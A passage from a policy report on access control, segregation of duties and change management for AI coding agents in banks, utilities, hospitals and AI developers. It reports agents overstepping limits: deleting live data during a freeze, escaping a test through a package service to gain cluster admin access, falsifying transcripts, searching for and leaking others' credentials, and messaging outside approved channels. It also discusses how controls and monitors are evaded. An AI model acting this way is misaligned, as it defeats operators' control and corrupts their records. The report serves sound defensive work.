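| Restricting agents' credentials, activities and systems, and isolating test environments from live operations | Two |
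| Limiting how long agents can keep working, putting passwords and records out of their reach, and planning how to continue if an agent has to be shut down | One |

The same people may be counted in more than one row, so the numbers cannot be added up. Reuters calls them banking and industry sources, so some may work for suppliers or trade groups. Such people can know what banks are doing, but nobody outside the banks has checked whether the new controls are in place or work.

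Most of the measures address a known failure. Isolated test environments address the one at Replit, keeping passwords out of agents' reach addresses the one at PocketOS, and keeping records out of their reach addresses the falsified transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

A limit on running time could stop an agent that keeps looking for a way around an obstacle. It would probably do less against agents that share a message board, as OpenAI's did, because one agent can leave its findings for the next. A bank would also have to prevent agents from passing information to each other outside approved channels.

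Planning for a shutdown makes the other controls easier to use. If a bank relies on an agent to process payments and has no alternative, its staff will hesitate to disconnect the agent while they investigate a warning. A bank that has practised running without the agent can disconnect it before investigating, which Knight Capital failed to do with its router.

BNY gave its digital employees logins in 2025, but the wording of the decision to bring agents into existing identity programs suggests that at some other banks agents were still at least partly outside those programs in late 2026. Bringing them in may not be enough. At the lender Guda and colleagues describe, agents already had accounts that access reviews covered, but the identity program could not limit an account to one task.

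All the measures in the table restrict access, monitor for harm or limit the damage. None of them requires a second person to approve an agent's code before release. That omission is understandable because the measures respond to agents that broke out of a test, which code approval would not have prevented.

Tighter controls also have a drawback. One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. If newer models are better at finding security flaws, a bank that delays adopting them may leave its systems vulnerable for longer. The OCC had published its framework for examining banks' agents less than three weeks before the Reuters report, so some banks may have been preparing for examiners' questions as well as for attacks.

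### The FINOS measure on least privilege

Banks can find detailed instructions for restricting agents in the *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a free catalogue of AI risks and measures against them written by members of FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation. The second version added six pairs of risks and measures for agents, according to FINOS's *Introducing AIGF v2.0*. The third came out on October 26, 2026.

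FINOS's *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* is the measure most relevant to production credentials. Under it, a firm should record which tools and data each type of agent can use, with a business reason for each permission. An agent's permissions should shrink when it is idle and expire when its task ends or its time runs out. A person must approve any temporary increase in access. The firm should also review all permissions periodically and remove those it no longer needs.

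Enforcement begins with a "tool manager", a program that sits between the agent and the bank's systems. If the payments agent asks to install a package, for example, the tool manager checks the agent's identity and role, and whether the agent's permissions cover the request. It then either passes the request on or refuses it and logs the attempt.

This works only if the agent has no other route. A coding agent usually has one, because it can run commands on the computer it works on, and a command can contact another system directly. FINOS therefore adds a second barrier in the operating system. The agent cannot start other programs itself. A small program called a broker starts them on its behalf, and only if they are on a list of permitted programs. FINOS also notes that a rule in the agent's instructions is "guidance, not enforcement", as Jason Lemkin discovered when Replit's agent ignored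 his freeze.

A list of permitted programs is still too coarse, because the command that deletes a temporary folder may differ from the one that deletes everything on a server only in the location given. The broker therefore has to check each command's arguments as well as its name. It should also reveal little when it refuses a command, because a detailed error message could help an agent that keeps trying variations find a gap in the rules.

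A coding agent also has to run new code, such as its own tests. No list can cover that code in advance, so FINOS recommends running it in a sandbox, a short-lived isolated environment with no credentials and, by default, no network connection. The sandbox returns a proposed change or a test report, and a separate, controlled step applies the change. In the payments fix, the agent could write and test its code in the sandbox without being able to affect payments, while the release system waits for approvals. PocketOS's agent could not have reached the company's hosting provider from such a sandbox.

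FINOS acknowledges that the broker does not detect code that runs inside a permitted program without starting a new one. Installing a software package also runs other people's code, so FINOS advises firms to do this in a controlled step outside the agent's session. This advice is sensible because OpenAI's agents escaped through the service that installed their packages. FINOS also expects the extra checks to slow systems down and warns that very tight permissions can make an agent less useful.

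The measure is weaker on segregation of duties. It says that no single agent should complete a high-risk process from start to finish, which would prevent one agent from writing, testing and releasing the payments fix. But it recommends that several agents of different types approve high-risk operations, and requires a person only above a risk threshold that the firm sets. A firm with a high threshold could therefore follow this advice, release a change with no person involved, and fall short of the FFIEC handbooks.

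FINOS members include the firms that would apply the measure, and no supervisor requires them to use it. Its publication therefore shows what some of the industry's engineers consider good practice, but not how many banks follow it.

### How common the controls are

JPMorganChase says firms have not adopted such controls uniformly, which is the best available statement on how widely banks use them. The "several" banks Reuters mentions could be a handful of the thousands in the United States. BNY is not typical, since it moved earlier than most banks and has publicized its program.

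A survey could give a better estimate if it covered a representative sample of banks and asked about accounts instead of policies. Almost any bank can say that it applies least privilege to agents. The lender that Guda and colleagues describe could have said so while its agents were running on accounts with far too much access. A survey could instead ask how many agents can change production, how many share an account with other software, and how many have a permission that nobody can justify, though fewer banks may be able to answer those questions.

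## Where the rules do not fit agents

Applying the rules to the payments fix and to real failures exposes five gaps. In each, a bank can follow the wording of a rule and still lose the protection it was meant to provide. Logs can record the wrong actor, a second agent can repeat the first one's mistake, and agents can make changes faster than people can read them. Access reviews can miss agents that exist only briefly, and a combination of individually safe permissions can be dangerous.

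### Logs that record the wrong actor

When an agent works through a developer's login, every system it uses records its actions under the developer's name. Suppose payments start failing at 3 a.m., and the log shows that the setting for resending transfers was changed by a developer who was asleep. Investigators would begin by calling that developer. If the developer had three agents running that night, the log would not show which one made the change.

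Developers answer for the agents they start, so a log with the developer's name in it shows who is accountable, but the name does not help anyone reconstruct what happened. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, separate the two by giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier and registered purpose, while a named person remains responsible for it. They note that ordinary logs often record the user, the system and the time but omit the agent's purpose, its owner, the model version and any rule that a request failed.

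Separate identities for agents are the best answer, and BNY's digital employees show that a large bank can introduce them. But the log can still record the wrong name in two ways.

An agent with its own login may still use someone else's credential. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Any system that accepts such a token will record the original holder as the user, so stray credentials make it harder to trace who acted as well as to limit access.

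An agent may also start another agent and give it part of the task. The new agent receives its instructions in the same form as it would from a person, so the task looks fully authorized. Anthropic checks the task at the handover, while it can still be compared with the user's request. A bank could do the same and log the whole chain, from the person through each agent to the command.

### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

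Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a day and 50 of them (5 percent) are faulty. A reviewer who misses 10 percent of the faulty changes would let 5 through each day, and a reviewer who misses 60 percent would let 30 through, although the approval records would look the same.

A second reviewer also helps less if both tend to miss the same faults. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10 percent of faults would together miss 1 percent. If 5 percent of changes are faulty, 0.05 percent of all changes would be faulty and get through. If the second reviewer instead misses 60 percent of the faults that got past the first, the figure would be 0.3 percent, six times as high.

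There is good evidence that AI models make the same mistakes. The most relevant study for software, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. This time, coding agents from five products wrote the program, and the researchers ran a million inputs through each of the 48 versions that passed an entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many versions contained the same geometrical error, and shared failures occurred across products and programming languages. A bank therefore cannot assume that an agent from another supplier is an independent reviewer.

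*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how many independent votes a group of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes is n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine models were worth 2.18 votes. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three sets of questions. By this formula, two reviewers whose errors were as correlated as the models' would be worth about 1.4 votes.

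Studies in other fields also found that models make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. None of these studies tested code review, and models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when they choose from a short list than when they write code.

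Models may also favour their own output. Most of the models tested in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) rated text from their own model or family more highly than people did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar bias even when models graded text against set criteria. The bias was stronger when a model recognized the text as its own.

The evidence that reviewing agents favour their own work is weaker than the evidence on shared errors. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and found that uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured bias. For code, *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that the clearest case of this bias was largely a preference for code with written documentation, and the bias was no longer significant after the researchers standardized the style.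 For a bank, a mistake that both agents make is probably a bigger danger than a reviewing agent that favours its own work.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides miss rates for code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final version. The last column applies each miss rate to a bank where 5 percent of changes are faulty.

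| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Good drafts broken | Faulty changes left, if the reviewer breaks nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 3.5% |
| Claude | GPT | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 3.5% |
| GPT | GPT | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 1.8% |
| GPT | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 1.1% |

A miss rate of 60 percent is therefore realistic. Review by the same model can still help, because GPT repaired most of its own faulty drafts. A different model did not always do better, since GPT repaired no more of Claude's faulty drafts than Claude did. The reviewer's ability seems to matter as well as its independence. Claude produced only ten faulty drafts, so the repair rates for them are rough, and both companies have since released newer models.

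The broken drafts suggest that a reviewing agent should be able to reject a change but not rewrite it, because it would then be the author of code that nobody has reviewed. The agent may still reject good work, which wastes time but does not put a fault into production. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models can be too critical of correct code, especially when given more elaborate instructions.

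The best argument for using agents as reviewers is that they can add to other checks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the author's model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so that model may just have been a better reviewer.

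Ron and colleagues also found that having three versions of the program vote on each answer cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the versions share, and much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor version that accounted for more than half of all failures.

The 1986 experiment showed that people share blind spots too, so replacing the second agent with a person does not guarantee independence. Planting faults can expose rubber-stamping, and it can also measure shared blind spots if the faults are like those the bank's coding agent tends to make. The bank should repeat the test when either model changes.

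### More changes than people can read

If a bank's agents make 1,000 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take about 167 hours a day. The bank would need 21 people reading code for eight hours without a break, or 28 if they can read carefully for only six. A rule that requires a person's approval rarely specifies how long the review must take, so the bank could comply with five reviewers who spend two minutes on each change.

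When coding agents ask permission before each command, users approve 97 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure was 93 percent. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic ran a more informative experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. About 17 percent refused early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check using a separate AI model blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

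Anthropic sells the agent and published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with the automated check. The testers also judged single commands in an artificial environment where mistakes could not hurt them. An engineer who releases payments code has more reason to be careful. But low stakes do not easily explain why testers did so much worse later in a session, and a bank's reviewers could tire in the same way.

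Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch the control off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests turned off.

The best response is to ask people fewer questions and choose ones they can answer well. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3 percent of single commands. This suggests that people read plans, though some users may have rejected them because they changed their minds. In the payments fix, a person could approve the definition of a duplicate payment before the agent starts and the finished change before release. Automatic checks could cover the commands in between.

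A bank could also have people review only the riskiest changes. If it picks 100 of the 1,000 and allows half an hour for each, it needs about seven reviewers. The other 900 changes then depend on automatic checks, which also make mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its automatic check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still advises users to review an agent's high-stakes changes to production themselves.

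The bank's other option is to release no more changes than its reviewers can read. This gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive, but the bank can do it immediately and without new technology.

### Accounts that exist for minutes

Yearly and half-yearly access reviews only work for accounts that still exist when the reviewer checks them. Suppose a bank starts 1,000 agents a day and gives each its own account for 20 minutes. On average, about 14 of these accounts would exist at any moment. A half-yearly review of current accounts would cover only those 14 of the more than 180,000 created since the last review, and they would be gone before anyone had finished checking them. Giving each agent a separate identity solves the problem of attribution but increases the number of accounts that reviews miss.

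Just-in-time access is the best reply, because it checks the permission when the agent asks for it. For the payments fix, it could work as follows:

1. The agent writes and tests the code without any production credential.
2. When the package is ready, the agent asks to install it, giving the ticket number and the package's fingerprint.
3. A program outside the agent's control checks that the right people have approved that package.
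4. The program issues a token that can install that package once, within the next ten minutes.
5. The release system checks the token, installs the package and marks the token as used.

The token expires if the agent never uses it. The agent needs a new token to install a different package or to install the same one again.

The bank can then examine the rules for issuing tokens in its periodic review, since these rules change slowly enough for a half-yearly check. A program can compare the tokens issued each day with the approved tickets. A bank that also has to review individual access rights can check the record of what each short-lived account received.

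This arrangement moves the standing privilege to the program that issues the tokens. Anyone who can edit that program's rules can let an agent install anything, so the bank has to protect the program at least as well as it protected the old credential. Gong and colleagues want changes to such controls to have the same separation of duties and records as the transactions the controls govern.

Short-lived tokens also need narrow permissions. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, so a ten-minute token with the same permissions would not have prevented the deletion. If a person had to approve every token, the bank would recreate the stream of requests that people stop reading. It is better for people to approve the change and for the program to issue the token based on that approval.

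### Permissions that are dangerous together

An access review usually examines one account at a time, so it can miss what several agents could do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a test for this. Least privilege is based only on an agent's own permissions, while least autonomy also accounts for the permissions of other agents that the agent could influence.

In one of Parisel's examples, a requesting agent writes a market-risk report and puts evidence in a review queue. A deciding agent reads that evidence and records a decision, which can give the requesting agent access to the release it asked for. The requesting agent cannot approve anything, and the deciding agent cannot use the release, so a review of each account separately would probably find nothing wrong. But the requesting agent supplies the evidence for its own approval, and if that evidence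 is wrong, the deciding agent may approve a request it should have refused.

Parisel's method flags the pair if three conditions hold:

- One agent can influence the other, because it can write something the other reads or because the two can exchange messages.
- Their permissions are far enough apart in the organization for the influence to matter.
- The agent that could be influenced can approve something for the other.

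The distance between two resources is d = F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both, counting the whole company as 0, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the resources are. In the example, the report belongs to finance, and the deciding agent can also read a deployment policy that belongs to engineering. Both departments are in the operations division, one level below the company, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance is 1.75 / 8, or about 0.219. The example uses the same value as its threshold, so the influence counts and the method flags the pair.

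A system satisfies least autonomy if it has no flagged pair, someone has authorized every influence above the threshold, and the combined permissions of each agent and the agents it can influence are not too far apart.

The distance measure suits a bank poorly in one respect, because segregation of duties matters just as much inside a payments team as between departments. If all the resources belonged to one small unit within finance, at level 3, the distance would be about 0.014 and the method would ignore the pair. The bank could lower the threshold, but it would then have to examine many more pairs. The method also ignores the order in which agents act, and gives the same distance to reading a resource as to deleting it. Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company, so it is unclear how many useful warnings it would give at a real one.

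A bank can use the main idea without the formula by listing, for each agent that approves something, what the agent reads and who can write that material. The list would show, for example, whether an approving agent relies on a test report that the coding agent wrote.

### Authority kept outside the model

Just-in-time access applies a broader idea that Gong and colleagues call authority–inference separation. The AI model proposes an action, and ordinary software outside the model allows or blocks it. The agent has no standing authority to act, however high its confidence.

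The agent has to put its proposal into a fixed form. For a payment, the form includes the amount, the recipient, the payment route, the agent's identity and the person responsible. The software compares these with the bank's limits, its current policy and any approvals the payment needs. It always makes the same decision on the same request under the same conditions, and records a reason code. The agent can attach an explanation, but this does not affect the decision.

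If the software allows the payment, it issues a token. The payment system carries out the request only if the token is genuine, matches the request exactly, has not expired and is unused. If the recipient changes after the check, the token no longer matches and the payment fails.

Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on 8 valid requests and 36 improper ones, such as requests with a missing approval or an outdated policy. With direct access to the payment system, the simulated agent got all 36 improper requests through. When the checks were part of the software that ran the agent, 20 got through. With separate software and tokens, none did. All three arrangements accepted the valid requests. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and used no live AI model, so the results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how it would perform at a bank.

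Anthropic's automatic check works differently, because a model makes the decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Ordinary software would avoid that error by looking for a recorded approval of the exact action. However, a model may detect a danger that nobody wrote a rule for. A bank could use both and let either one block an action.

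Neither the software nor the token can catch a mistaken action if it is permitted. If the agent misreads "duplicate payment" and the reviewer and the system's owner approve its fix, the fingerprint matches and the token is valid, so the release system installs the faulty code. Gong and colleagues leave it to people to correct a "wrong but valid instruction." Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent pursuing its assigned goal can create problems that are hard to spot in real time and can compound as the agent continues.

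Automated checks on an agent's requests are less effective for software releases than for payments. Much of what matters about a payment is the amount and the recipient, and software can check both. A request to install a package can identify the package and the server, but it can't show whether the code is correct. A bank can control which code an agent installs by keeping the authority to approve installations outside the model, but it still needs a good reviewer to find mistakes in that code.

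### Which gaps need new rules

| Gap | What a bank can do under present rules | What still needs a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong actor in the log | Give each agent its own identity and a named owner | Nothing essential, though guidance would help |
| Shared blind spots | Keep a person as approver and measure what each reviewer misses | Whether a second agent can count as the independent party |
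| Too many changes to read | Limit releases, and send the riskiest changes to people | Which changes need a person's approval |
| Short-lived accounts | Use just-in-time access and review the rules for issuing it | Nothing essential |
| Dangerous combinations | Check who supplies the evidence for each approval | Whether a bank must assess its agents' permissions together |

Banks can close the gaps in attribution and timing by giving agents separate identities and just-in-time access. The current rules on identity and access reviews may not require either practice, but they allow both, and guidance could make them standard.

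Supervisors need a rule on independent approval because the existing texts differ. The US handbooks and Singapore's "never alone" principle call for more than one person but are not binding, while the EU's binding standard refers to independent functions. A supervisor could require a human approver for every change, or accept a second agent if the bank showed that this agent missed few of the first agent's faults. The second option would benefit banks with good evidence, but they would have to repeat the tests whenever a model changed. For systems that move money, the miss rates measured so far support requiring a human approver.

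That requirement would achieve little if the reviewer had only two minutes for each change, so a rule on independence also has to cover reviewers' capacity. It could name the changes that always need human review, such as those to code that moves money, and require banks to show that reviewers have time to read them. A bank could then use automatic checks for minor changes without claiming that a person had read them all.

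Combined permissions need at least a clearer interpretation of existing rules. The closest existing rule is the EU's ban on combinations of access rights that get around a control, but a bank could read it as covering only a single account's rights. Supervisors could explain that it also covers the combined rights of agents that can influence one another. Least autonomy is too untested to write into a rule, but a simpler requirement would deal with Parisel's example: whoever requests an approval must not be able to alter the evidence it depends on.

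## Whether other sectors could use the bank rules

Power companies, hospitals and AI developers also run live systems that an agent could damage. They could adopt most of the bank rules by changing a few words. But banks follow those rules partly because of institutions that many other sectors lack.

### What makes banks follow the rules

US law generally requires an on-site examination of each insured bank every 12 to 18 months, and the OCC assigns full-time teams of examiners to the largest national banks. If examiners doubt that a release system blocks unapproved packages, they can ask the bank to try installing one. In a sector without examiners, outsiders may not ask for such a test until after a failure.

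Examination findings are confidential, so a bank can show an examiner that 40 agents share one account without telling its customers and potential attackers. But confidentiality also prevents other banks from learning from the finding.

Internal auditors look for weaknesses between examinations. They caught the outdated policy at the lender that Guda and colleagues describe, but missed many weaknesses at Capital One.

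Supervisors can also threaten a bank's survival, because a bank cannot operate for long without its charter and deposit insurance. A fine is a weaker threat, since a firm can treat it as a cost of doing business.

Banks also have decades of records of who may do what. Singapore's rule that users cannot give an agent more permissions than they have themselves depends on these records. At a company where every engineer is an administrator, the rule allows every agent to be an administrator too.

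### The three controls in three other sectors

The closest equivalent to the bank rules in the electricity sector is the set of Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and they bind US utilities once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The closest equivalent in US health care is the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects electronic patient information. AI developers mostly set their own rules for internal access.

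| | Electricity | US health care | AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access now | Authorization based on need, and quarterly checks that people with access have it | Access only for people and programs with granted rights, and a unique identifier for each user | Company policies and voluntary government advice |
| Bank rules would add | The same checks for agents' accounts, and permissions for a single occasion | Fixed dates for access reviews, and tighter limits on privileged accounts | A binding duty to limit and review each agent's permissions |
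| Segregation of duties now | No general rule | No general rule | Some two-person approval, mainly against theft of models |
| Bank rules would add | An approver who did not request or make the change | The same | A second person for agents' changes to shared systems |
| Change management now | Authorization and security checks, with testing for the most critical systems | A fresh evaluation when systems change, but no release procedure | Company policies |
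| Bank rules would add | A prepared way to reverse each change | Testing, approval and a rollback plan | The same, with records that an outsider can check |
| Who would check | NERC's regional bodies, which already audit utilities | The health department's Office for Civil Rights, which acts mostly after complaints and breaches | No regular US examiner, only outside evaluators whom the developer invites |

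### Electricity: similar rules, written around people

The CIP standards are the most similar to the bank rules. They apply to computer systems that could affect the wholesale power grid, such as those in control centres. The institutions are similar too, because six regional bodies audit utilities, and NERC and FERC don't disclose which utilities break the standards. But a regulator can hardly shut down a utility, because its customers need power.

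The access rules have the same weakness as the EU's rule on identity. Utilities must check the background of people who get access to critical systems, train them, and cut off their remote access within 24 hours if they are dismissed. None of these requirements fits an agent. A utility could also argue that its quarterly check covers only individuals, not an agent's machine account.

The rules on changes fit better because they apply to the system, whoever changes it. If an agent installed a new version of the software that balances supply and demand, the utility would have to authorize the change and check that it had not weakened security. But the engineer who directed the agent could also authorize the change. Requiring an independent approver, as the EU standard does, would prevent this.

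The bank rules are less useful for the grid because a wrong command to a circuit breaker can cut power or damage equipment at once, whereas a bank that rolls back a faulty release can usually correct its customers' balances afterwards. Control room staff also sometimes have to act within seconds, which leaves no time for a second approval. Automatic limits outside the agent, like those the Market Access Rule requires of brokers, would suit such commands better.

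The industry has not settled how the standards apply to AI. A commentary on Energy Central says specialists are discussing how, rather than whether, to extend the standards so that utilities can use AI with these systems. It adds that almost all the standards were written before generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. Richard Schlottmann, who works for a compliance consultancy, says AI changes how utilities can support and document compliance, but not their basic obligations (Schlottmann, in *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*). NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) examines whether the standards still give enough basic protection against new risks.

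Detailed rules in this sector have also been slow to catch up with technology. Virtualization, which runs several separate virtual computers on one physical machine, had been common in business for well over a decade when FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified standards to address it. A standard written for today's agents could take just as long to arrive.

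### Health care: better wording, weaker checks

One part of the HIPAA Security Rule fits agents better than most bank rules do. It requires hospitals, insurers and their suppliers to limit access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights, so an agent clearly needs its own grant. The rule also requires a unique name or number for each user, although a hospital could dispute whether an agent is a user.

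The rule contains much less on changing software, because its purpose is to protect patient information. Suppose an agent confuses milligrams with micrograms while fixing a program that calculates drug doses. The rule requires the hospital to protect records from improper alteration and to reassess its security when its systems change. It does not require the hospital to have a second person approve the fix or to have a plan for reversing it. These two requirements are the most useful things a hospital could take from the bank rules.

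In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a revision of the HIPAA Security Rule. Under the current rule, a firm can replace some safeguards with alternatives or document why a safeguard is unreasonable in its case. The revision would remove most of that discretion. It would require multi-factor authentication, an inventory of technology, a yearly compliance audit and separate identities for administrative work. The inventory would help a hospital find its agents, and separate identities would make it harder for an agent to gain an administrator's powers through an ordinary login. But the revision would not require an independent approver for each change.

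Some of the bank rules could harm patients if a hospital copied them unchanged. A bank can hold a suspicious payment until morning, but a doctor may need a patient's record immediately. The Security Rule already requires a procedure for emergency access. A hospital that adopted just-in-time access for its agents would need a similar exception for staff, with a review afterwards.

The bigger difference is in enforcement. The Office for Civil Rights can impose penalties, but it has no resident examiners and audits only occasionally. A clinic could ignore every bank rule, and the office might not find out until patients' data leaked.

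### AI developers: the most capable agents and the fewest rules

AI developers use their own agents to write code and run experiments on internal systems. The developers' equivalent of a bank's production systems includes the clusters that train models, the software that monitors agents and the stored models. In July, OpenAI's test agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

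Much of what developers publish concerns the agents they sell. OpenAI runs its Codex coding agents in isolated environments where network access is off by default and the agent can edit only files in its workspace. Anthropic recommends isolating both files and the network, because an agent that escapes one form of isolation can then bypass the other. These limits are sound, but readers cannot tell from them what either company's agents can reach on that company's own systems.

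Developers have also adopted two-person approval for some purposes. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that, to make its models harder to steal, it required two parties to authorize access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and had strengthened its change management. The announcement did not specify whether a second person must approve an agent's change to training code or monitoring software. OpenAI's new rules on who can approve restarting a test are closer to segregation of duties for agents, but they apply after something has gone wrong.

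The most specific official advice is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which three US agencies published in October. Besides NIST, they are the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, and some may also suit companies that deploy them. Its technical controls include:

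- limiting each agent to the access its task needs
- using computers once and then discarding them
- restricting agents' messages to intended channels
- sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a list of permitted destinations where possible
- building a way to stop agents quickly

The three agencies' new advice overlaps with the bank rules but rests on a different assumption. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities." Under the bank rules, a stray credential is a weakness that an intruder or a dishonest employee might use, whereas a developer following the new advice has to assume that its own agent will find it.

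The agencies also define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's limits. Replit's deletion of live data during a freeze would probably qualify. They define a near-miss separately. In May, OpenAI saw an agent on an unsanctioned message board, which might have been a near-miss. Banks could benefit from adding this category, because an agent that searches for other people's tokens and finds none leaves no damage to report.

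The main thing the bank rules could add to the technical controls on the list is a second person's approval. A developer could require it before an agent changes something that other work depends on, such as a shared cluster, a monitoring program or the rules that issue credentials. The approver should be someone who did not direct the agent. Requiring approval for every experiment would be pointless, because an agent may run hundreds in a day on isolated machines. Banks draw the same boundary between test systems and production.

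It is less clear who would check compliance. The three agencies advise developers to work with independent auditors and evaluators, but in a voluntary audit the auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show. New York's RAISE Act could eventually bring bank supervision practices to AI companies, since it puts the state's financial regulator in charge of overseeing large developers.

### Work that crosses sectors

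NIST has two projects that could extend the same controls to every sector. In the first, on agent identity, Booth and colleagues propose to build working examples with commercial products and publish a guide to them. One example might cover software development and deployment. The project would begin with agents inside organizations and leave out unknown agents from elsewhere, so it would not initially help a company facing an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

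In their paper, they ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. A bank that gives an agent a token for one approved package has an answer for releases, but not for the earlier stage, when the agent is still looking for the fault and may need to read files that nobody anticipated. The project was still at the planning stage on November 10, when Galluzzo presented what NIST had learned from the public's responses. Two weeks earlier, Booth (2026) had turned to design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

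The second project adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which already includes segregation of duties and change control. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes planned "overlays", which select and adjust the controls for a particular kind of system. ("Super intelligence" means AI here, as it does at the OCC.) There will be separate overlays for single agents, for several agents working together and for AI developers. An earlier version of the project page, from NIST (2025), also included a plan to match the catalogue to practices written for developers.

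The overlays could do more than the identity project to spread segregation of duties, because a hospital and an AI company could both start from the same list. But the only overlay draft on the project page is an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts and does not act. A company deciding now whether its agent may release code will have to do so without the other overlays.

On May 1, CISA (2026), the NSA and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance for any organization that uses agents. The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends a separate identity for each agent, just-in-time credentials for privileged actions and logs that agents cannot write to. It also recommends that the people who design or operate the system, rather than the agent, decide which actions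 need human approval.

To segregate duties, the agencies suggest giving agents separate roles, such as one that reads information and another that acts on it. Several agents may approve a moderate-stakes action, but a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval. Under this guidance, a bank could let agents alone approve a minor change to an internal web page. The payments fix would need a person's approval, though the guidance does not bar the developer who directed the agent from giving it.

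The guidance is stricter than any of the bank rules in one respect, because it tells organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out giving an agent a release token for a payments system, a control centre or a hospital's dosing software. The guidance is voluntary, and companies that already rely on agents for important code are unlikely to follow it in full.

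Researchers, AI companies and government institutes have reached a similar consensus on access. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries set out priorities for AI safety research and ten principles for managing agents. The first is least privilege, which means that an agent's permissions should fit its current task and change as the task does, and that any increase needs explicit authorization. The contributors divide the work among the agent's developer, the organization that deploys it and the cloud company that isolates it. This usefully corrects rules that hold only one firm responsible.

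The ten principles also include human oversight, but not segregation of duties. International agreement is therefore much more advanced on limiting an agent's access than on having someone independent approve its actions.

### The case for copying the rules

NIST is the clearest supporter of building on existing controls. Its August blog post *Back to the Future* argues that agents are reviving problems security staff have struggled with for decades: shared credentials, passwords that never expire, excessive access and approval requests that people stop reading. NIST expects solutions for agents to build on established practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want organizations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks.

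The PocketOS deletion supports this view for access control, because a narrower token would have prevented it and would work equally well at a power company. The lender's access review is also evidence that the controls can work, but nobody has measured whether banks have fewer agent failures than other companies.

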